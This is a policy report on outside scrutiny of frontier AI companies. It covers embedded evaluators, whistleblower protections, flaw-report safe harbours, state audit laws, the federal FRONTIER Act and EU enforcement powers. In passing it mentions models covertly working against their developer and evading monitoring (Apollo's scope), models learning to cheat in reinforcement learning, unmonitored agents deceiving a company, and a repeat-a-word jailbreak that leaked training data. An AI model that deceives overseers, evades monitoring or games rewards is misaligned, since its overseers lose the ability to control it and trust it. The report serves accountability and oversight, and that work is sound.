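Anthropic's lower tiers show how a company can influence an evaluator without vetoing anything. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

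Giving a new partner more trust after working together for a while is sensible, but it means that SecureBio must write its review while Anthropic is deciding whether to promote it. After a harsh review, SecureBio might not get the access it needs to write better ones. Anthropic could avoid this by announcing the conditions for promotion in advance, such as secure data handling and technical competence, and excluding the review's conclusions from them.

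### What METR has published from inside Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November on the pace of AI research at Anthropic is the first substantial publication from a long stay inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, held some fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. This came to about 28 person-weeks of work, compared with at most 18 person-days on site for the Hugging Face investigators.

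METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. An outsider could have calculated some of this from public scores, but would have lacked the internal data and interviews that METR used to interpret it.

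METR also compared Anthropic's private claims with its public ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

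The public statement was true, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2. But it hid how close the estimate was to that figure, which also appears in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and readers had no way to discover this themselves. Findings like this require both access to internal documents and permission to discuss them.

However, METR did not publish it under the terms announced in October. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from the November report, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold. The comparison of the two versions was published because Anthropic allowed it, so it does not show that METR can publish an unwelcome finding if Anthropic objects.

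The narrower rules may not have changed the result much. If one of the categories agreed in October covers information that could help other developers move faster, METR's next report on the subject could have the same gaps. METR's right to criticise redactions would then matter, because METR could at least tell readers when it thought Anthropic had applied the category too broadly.

### OpenAI's four agreements

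In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who tested a model before release needed its approval to publish their results (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). OpenAI also had the final say over which parts of their reports appeared in its own release documents.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce studies how models behave and how well companies test them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the analysis of what happens inside a model. The table gives the terms as OpenAI and the four organisations have described them.

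| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | No fixed term reported | Six weeks | No fixed term reported |
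| Access to models and data | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data, test results, monitoring systems | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, including unreleased ones; the tests, their results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Access to staff | People OpenAI has approved; others only with OpenAI's involvement | No specific terms reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | No specific terms reported |
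| Right to publish | Two reports | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | A report under its own editorial control, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Findings as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Grounds for redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

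In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for succeeding, which can also teach it to cheat. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI selected. This freedom is valuable, and choosing "the largest run" is fairly neutral because OpenAI could not simply pick the one with the fewest problems. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A wider study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further negotiation.

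Goodfire's placement is the least like external accountability. On his Substack, thezvi, Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults in training. That may well prevent more harm than a critical report would, but it is closer to the work of a company's own safety specialists. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire at least values its independence.

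Apollo will assess four of OpenAI's claims: that training did not reward models for undermining the company's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will also publish the questions it could not assess.

The agreement is less clear about who decides what to redact. Apollo writes that OpenAI "may request" redactions, which suggests that Apollo could refuse. But according to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI says that assessors publish after it has redacted confidential information. If OpenAI makes the final decision, it can remove the evidence for an embarrassing conclusion, even though it can't remove the conclusion itself for being embarrassing. Readers would then have to take an alarming conclusion on trust, and OpenAI could easily dispute it.

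### The attestation rule

Apollo also agreed that it can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that 5% of the company's agents run without monitoring. Apollo can use the figure if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can look for proof in the company's records. If Apollo has access to the right records, it can establish the finding itself, though OpenAI might still argue that the figure is confidential. Without that access, Apollo can only tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this leaves a gap.

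Such a rule is reasonable because the engineer may have misunderstood the system or may be describing a fault that colleagues have already fixed. A formal attestation is also better evidence than an informal remark, because the company has to check the statement and take responsibility for it. The rule also keeps employees' unchecked reassurances out of the report.

In practice, though, OpenAI will be more willing to confirm good news than bad, so the rule could bias the published evidence in its favour. A refusal is also hard to interpret. In an invented example, staff make 100 statements about problems that Apollo can't verify, and 80 of them are true. OpenAI refuses to confirm the 20 false ones and a quarter of the true ones, so half of its 40 refusals concern real problems. If it instead refused to confirm half of the true ones, two-thirds of its refusals would concern real problems (40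 of 60). Readers who see one refusal can't tell which case applies.

Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined. One refusal in 20 would look like ordinary caution, but 15 would be hard to explain. Apollo could also state whether OpenAI gave a reason.

The rule may also discourage staff from speaking. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a statement, OpenAI learns that somebody made it. If only four engineers know about the gap in monitoring, OpenAI can easily guess the source. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders, and Mowshowitz thinks this could discourage staff further. An engineer might say nothing to be safe, and OpenAI would then have no attestation to refuse.

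### How far the access resembles an employee's

OpenAI offers assessors much of what its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and discussions with researchers and engineers. But each assessor gets only what its evaluation requires. Employees also have particular jobs, but they can usually ask colleagues on other teams what is going wrong there.

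Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of OpenAI's four assessors appeared to have permission to talk to employees at all. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because staff tell evaluators what they are missing. A list of approved contacts makes this less likely, because the company can only list people it already thinks are relevant.

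None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other. Messages often show what people knew and when. For example, an engineer might have written in May that a new system wasn't connected to the monitoring, and a manager might have replied that connecting it could wait until after a launch. Test results and technical documents would probably not record that exchange. OpenAI has some reason to be careful, because messages also contain personal matters, and staff might write less frankly if outsiders were reading. It could still let assessors read the channels where staff discuss safety and monitoring.

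The limited scope probably matters more than either restriction. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. In the example of the unmonitored agents, METR would be studying a single training run, Transluce the alignment tests and Goodfire the inside of models. Apollo might find the gap by accident while checking whether models had misbehaved during internal use, because monitoring records can't show what unmonitored agents did.

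By METR's standard, the November agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. They give selected outsiders deep access to selected material for a limited time. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Nathan Calvin, another critic, considered METR's assignment extremely narrow but the four projects reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

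OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge.

There are no standards, as Anthropic had also said in September, but Anthropic gave METR much broader access within a month, so the lack of standards can't fully explain OpenAI's caution. A better defence is that OpenAI's assessors can concentrate on a few technical questions. Apollo's six people, if they work full time, will spend about two years of combined effort on four claims. They may well learn more about those claims than METR's six at Anthropic could while following the whole company. This is a good argument for the programme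 as research into model safety, but a weaker one for it as a check on whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

The first results should show how much the assessors can publish. Counting from the announcement, Transluce's six weeks end in late December 2026 and Apollo's four months end in mid-March 2027. Since the announcement, OpenAI has released some data on how its models have improved over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the release, but it came from the company and not from an assessor.

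Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would bring it much closer to examining the company's conduct. But they have agreed only on the intention, so Transluce will still need OpenAI's consent, probably at about the time it is finishing its first report.

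## Disclosure by staff and outside researchers without the company's consent

Every arrangement described so far needs the company's agreement at some point, if only to give reviewers access. Employees and outside researchers can disclose deficiencies without it. Employees already have the evidence but can lose their jobs for sharing it. Outside researchers can usually publish what they like, but they have to work from publicly available products and documents.

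### Why ordinary whistleblower law was not enough

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws did little to help. Those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

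California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals with part of this complaint. It bars frontier developers, which it defines by the computing power they use in training, from punishing certain employees for disclosing serious dangers to certain recipients. It also bars them from using a contract or policy to prevent such disclosures.

### Who can report what under SB 53

The strongest protection is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the term could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. A court may have to decide, so an engineer may not know before making a disclosure whether they are covered.

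A covered employee can report a danger even if the company has broken no law, but the danger must result from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A danger of 49 deaths would not qualify, as LawAI notes, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

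Violations of the law are easier to report. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports the company with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law, and SB 53 made some safety failures illegal. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks or how they manage them.

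Suppose again that a developer claims to monitor all its AI agents but fails to monitor 5% of them. If the developer is large and the claim concerns catastrophic risk, any employee who knows about the gap could probably report it as a false statement. If the company had never made the claim, and its framework did not require such monitoring, the employee would have to argue that the gap itself created a danger of catastrophe, which is much harder to show. A company's promises therefore partly determine what its staff can safely report, and a company that promises less faces fewer reports.

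The table combines SB 53 with the general law.

| Recipient | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Violation of the law, including SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | Covered employees | All employees |
| A colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Covered employees, if the colleague is also covered | All employees |
| California's Attorney General | Covered employees | All employees |
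| A federal authority | Covered employees | All employees |
| Another California agency | Not protected | All employees |
| An outside evaluator, such as METR | Not protected | Not protected |
| The press or the public | Not explicitly protected | Not explicitly protected |

The law does not list the board of directors, though a director probably counts as a person with authority over the employee. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

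None of the protected recipients has to tell the public, so customers might never hear about the unmonitored agents even if an employee reported them to the Attorney General with full legal protection. The Attorney General also has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, so the deficiency might go uncorrected.

### How strong the protection is

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that a protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. According to the text FindLaw publishes, a court can also order temporary relief before trial, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to grant it.

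Shifting the burden of proof to the company is valuable because the company usually holds the evidence of its own motives. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case of an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with her departure. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

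California can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating SB 53's whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit would be a stronger deterrent, but the employee has to bring it, probably while looking for another job.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the company's response, and send the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, though they need not send a report to an officer or director it accuses. The channel could bring the unmonitored agents to the board's attention quickly. But the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who made a report, which would be fairly easy if only a few people knew about the gap. An employee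 needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section.

Contractors get none of these protections, although AI companies often use them to test models and search for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

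### The federal bill

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and would not require the danger to meet SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Workers could report the danger to Congress, the Justice Department or their own supervisor, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

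Sources differ on whether the bill covers contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes them as covered, while Sayidali and colleagues describe protection for contractors as an improvement made in a later version. Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons proposed that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

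In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Another federal proposal could weaken California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and that the office of one of its authors said the package would bring California's frontier safety law under federal control. An early draft had its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on staff would depend on which protections survived.

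### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom the press identified as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. All three had worked on safety and recently expressed alarm in public. In September, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad he was allowed to say so.

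Balesni and Korbak had both been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and both linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said the company implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing and did not explain what he had said or when. Wang, by contrast, said the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it.

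OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a later statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. It did not describe the breach. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

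The two sides agree that the dismissals involved contact with an outside evaluator, but disagree about whether that contact broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule it believes they broke, so outsiders cannot judge whether dismissal was a reasonable response.

Both accounts could be partly right. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers said they had followed "the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. People who work quickly with outsiders during an emergency may follow a practice that everyone around them accepts and still break a written policy. They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.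 Clear rules would be useful regardless of who is right about the dismissals, because a cautious employee now has good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in November the company announced new assessments by METR and three other organisations. In a post that thezvi quotes, Balesni recalled that outside auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week. If so, the dismissals probably did not cause the narrow terms of those agreements.

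OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thinks the company can reassure staff that working with outsiders will not harm their careers only through credible signals, such as actions that require a sacrifice.

### Telling a private evaluator

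Even if Korbak's account is entirely correct, SB 53 probably did not protect what he told METR. METR is not a government authority, and its researchers do not legally count as his managers or colleagues, even if they have a desk and a laptop at the company. The general whistleblower law does not cover disclosures to private evaluators either, and Legisletter does not list them among the recipients for the federal bill.

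The researchers' conversations inside OpenAI might have had more protection. If one of them warned a director or senior executive about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and the warning contributed to that person's dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. It is unclear whether any of their warnings were of this kind.

Lawmakers could protect disclosures to evaluators that meet a security standard and that the company has already chosen to trust by signing an agreement with them. There is a good reason not to extend this protection to every organisation that calls itself an evaluator, since a competitor could set one up to collect trade secrets. Without a law protecting these disclosures, staff depend on policies the company can change, such as Anthropic's permission to share information with METR's team. SB 53 does not protect the evaluators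 themselves from retaliation either.

### Flaw reports and safe harbour

Outside researchers who work without a company's invitation have no job there to lose, but they can face other penalties. The company's terms of service may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, which safety researchers need to make. The company could close a researcher's account for this or, in the worst case, sue.

Shayne Longpre and more than thirty co-authors proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), drawing on software security, where outsiders have long reported faults to the companies responsible.

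- Researchers would submit standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. A report would identify the system, describe the flaw and help the company to reproduce it and judge its severity.
- Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, not only conventional security faults, and would offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules.
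- A shared system would pass reports to everyone affected. This matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's model as well.

In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as is common in software security. The wait gave OpenAI time to respond, but the researchers did not need its consent to publish.

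A disclosure programme's terms determine whether it preserves that freedom. When OpenAI offered rewards in 2025 for ways round its biological safeguards, it required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to defend for that subject, but a company could use the same terms to pay researchers to keep quiet about an embarrassing flaw. A safe harbour is most useful for accountability if it also protects researchers who publish without the company's approval after a fixed period.

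Even under ideal terms, flaw reports mostly reveal faults in products. They can show that a safeguard fails, and sometimes that a company's public claim about it is false. They can't show whether staff knew about the failure before release, whether they overruled a colleague who objected, or whether the company runs agents internally without monitoring them.

### Grading companies from public information

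Outsiders can also examine what companies disclose about their safety practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger control of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. Its staff collect evidence on leading companies from public documents, research and news reports, and ask the companies to complete a survey. Independent experts then grade each company in several areas and explain their reasons.

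For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each received some form of D. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that may become more capable than people. These grades predate the Hugging Face attack and the outside assessments of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the companies' current practice.

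The index can publish an unwelcome grade without a company's permission, and it grades even companies that ignore the survey. Unlike METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, it compares companies by name and does not let them withdraw. But the graders cannot demand documents or require staff to answer questions, so the index meets only part of Bovens' definition of accountability.

Two companies with the same published policies and survey answers could receive the same grade even if only one followed its policies. On whistleblowing, for example, the July 2025 edition credited OpenAI as the only company to have published its policy in full, which it did after press reports about its restrictive agreements with departing staff. Graders could verify this improvement, but they had no comparable way to check how OpenAI would treat an employee who told an evaluator more than the company wanted.

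Grading from public information may also discourage candour. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Graders might lower its mark for risk management as a result, while a competitor that never disclosed a similar gap would lose nothing. They could offset this by giving credit for the disclosure, but they would have to guess how many undisclosed gaps other companies have.

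### Combining inside evidence with outside publication

Staff and outsiders can achieve more together than alone. An employee who knows about the unmonitored agents can tell an outsider where to look, and the outsider can publish without losing a salary. Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI roughly followed this pattern. Staff knew about the restrictive agreements, the press made them public, and the company gave way even though the law offered little protection.

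That case was unusually easy to prove because a reporter could read the agreement. To prove that some agents ran unmonitored, a reporter would need the list of agents that ran and the list that the monitoring system recorded. An employee who copied those lists would almost certainly break company rules, and the company could then dismiss the employee for mishandling information without mentioning the deficiency. An employee who passed on only the 5% figure would take less risk, but the company could deny the figure and the reporter could not check it. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check it, though the law would not protect the employee for passing it on.

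## What laws and government bodies can compel and publish

A statute can compel a company to give outsiders access, which the company can refuse under any voluntary arrangement. But compulsory access doesn't by itself give anyone the power to publish. A legislature may require a company to hire an auditor and still let the company decide what the public reads. It may also give officials strong powers of investigation but bind them to secrecy.

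### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Otherwise, it mostly follows the two earlier laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

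The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to comply with it, from 1 January 2028. From the same date, they must hire a third party each year to check whether they have met this requirement and several others, including a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

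The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the law. But the law doesn't expressly mention interviews or live systems, so a company might argue that it owes the auditor only documents. The company can also make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

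The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. After receiving the report, the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

If a developer fails to monitor 5% of its AI agents but its framework commits it to monitoring all of them, the auditor should report the gap, provided that the auditor notices it and considers it material. The framework will probably mention monitoring, because it must cover the risk that models used internally will evade oversight. The company may lawfully redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, so it can't remove the finding just because it is embarrassing.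 It must also describe and justify each redaction. METR has often accepted worse terms, which allowed a company to remove any non-public information.

But the company decides what these grounds cover, and few people could tell if it redacted more than the law permits. State officials can request the report, but the law gives it to them only with the permitted redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. The auditor would notice an improper redaction immediately, but the company can bind the auditor to confidentiality, and the law gives the auditor no right to object in public.

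The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own framework, so an honest audit could provide the evidence for a fine. This gives the audit some force but also gives the company a reason to choose a lenient auditor. The law does not prevent the company from hiring a different auditor every year.

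### California and New York rely mainly on the companies' own reports

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither requires an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also state how far third parties were involved, though a company that involved none could comply by saying so.

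Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. One example is a death after a company loses control of a model. The gap in monitoring would not count by itself, but it might if an unmonitored agent deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California exempts the reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised, aggregated information about them, so customers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

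California's Attorney General can sue over violations of SB 53, and the law's whistleblower rules help officials learn of problems. A lawsuit would make an alleged deficiency public. New York is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. But neither state's law provides for an outsider to inspect each company regularly for deficiencies.

Two other California measures concern the outside bodies that assess AI companies. SB 813, which the state enacted after the Illinois law, deals with independent verification. In its original 2025 form, the bill would have let developers seek certification from private bodies approved by the state and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Such an offer might attract many companies, but one with poor safety practice could choose not to apply. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, proposed a state register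 of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help the public recognise bad auditors, but it would not give auditors access to a company or a right to publish.

Virginia has asked officials to study whether independent verification would work, according to DLA Piper (2026). In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the verifiers. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, details how such a system might operate.

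### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July text would create two kinds of examination, and the largest developers would have to undergo both (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
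|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, by totals over 36 months | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Question | Does the company comply with its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Examiner | An auditor the company hires | A federally licensed verifier the company hires |
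| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| First recipient of the report | The company | The company and the Commerce Department simultaneously |
| Publication | By the company within 30 days, with redactions | By the company within 30 days, with redactions that officials can review |

The verifier would have a right of access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, which is worded more clearly than in the Illinois text. The verifier would have to describe in the report any material restriction the company placed on access. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

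The department would receive the report at the same time as the company, so the company could not persuade the verifier to rewrite it before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to submit a plan to correct any deficiencies, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. Publication would be due on day 30. A company could therefore connect its unmonitored agents to monitoring before the public read about them, but the original finding would stay on record.

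The bill would also give verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. But the company would choose its verifier, and the July text doesn't stop it from switching to a more lenient one. The Commerce Department could perhaps limit this when it writes the detailed rules on independence.

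The bill's definitions could weaken the published findings, because it treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore find that 5% of a company's agents ran without monitoring, decide that the model's benefits outweighed the risk, and conclude that this was not a deficiency under the bill.

The other is in the list of things a company may redact, which includes its "risk-prevention mechanisms" as well as trade secrets and security matters. Monitoring is such a mechanism. A company has good reason to hide how its monitoring works, but the same wording could also let it hide that the monitoring doesn't work on some of the agents. The bill allows redactions only to the extent reasonably necessary, so the effect would depend largely on how officials applied that limit.

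Under the bill, the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme could ask for a review of a redaction that seemed too broad. Commerce's Under Secretary for AI Security would have 30 days to decide and could read the redacted text in private. The bill doesn't expressly provide for an order to restore the text, but a company that kept an improper redaction would be violating its duty to publish and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The verifier could not request a review, even though it would know best what was missing.

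The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company uses it only internally. The Secretary would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to correct the problem before issuing a provisional order of up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The Secretary would have to publish each final order and its factual basis, and the Secretary, not the company, would decide what to redact.

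The bill requires publication only of final orders, their renewals, and decisions to rescind an order. Congress would receive a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the public might never hear of the order if it lapsed because the company had corrected the problem.

None of this is law, and the next version may differ. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The July text would have threatened the Illinois law by stopping states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would let states keep laws that protect the public more strongly, but its full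 text was not yet available ten days later.

It may be hard to say whether the Illinois law or the federal bill is stronger, because Illinois has narrower grounds for redaction, while the federal bill would give examiners better access and send their findings straight to the government. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would make that judgement. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

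### The European Commission can investigate, but works under a duty of confidentiality

The European Union already has a regulator with the power to examine frontier models. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These companies must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

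Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including access to its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to correct a problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

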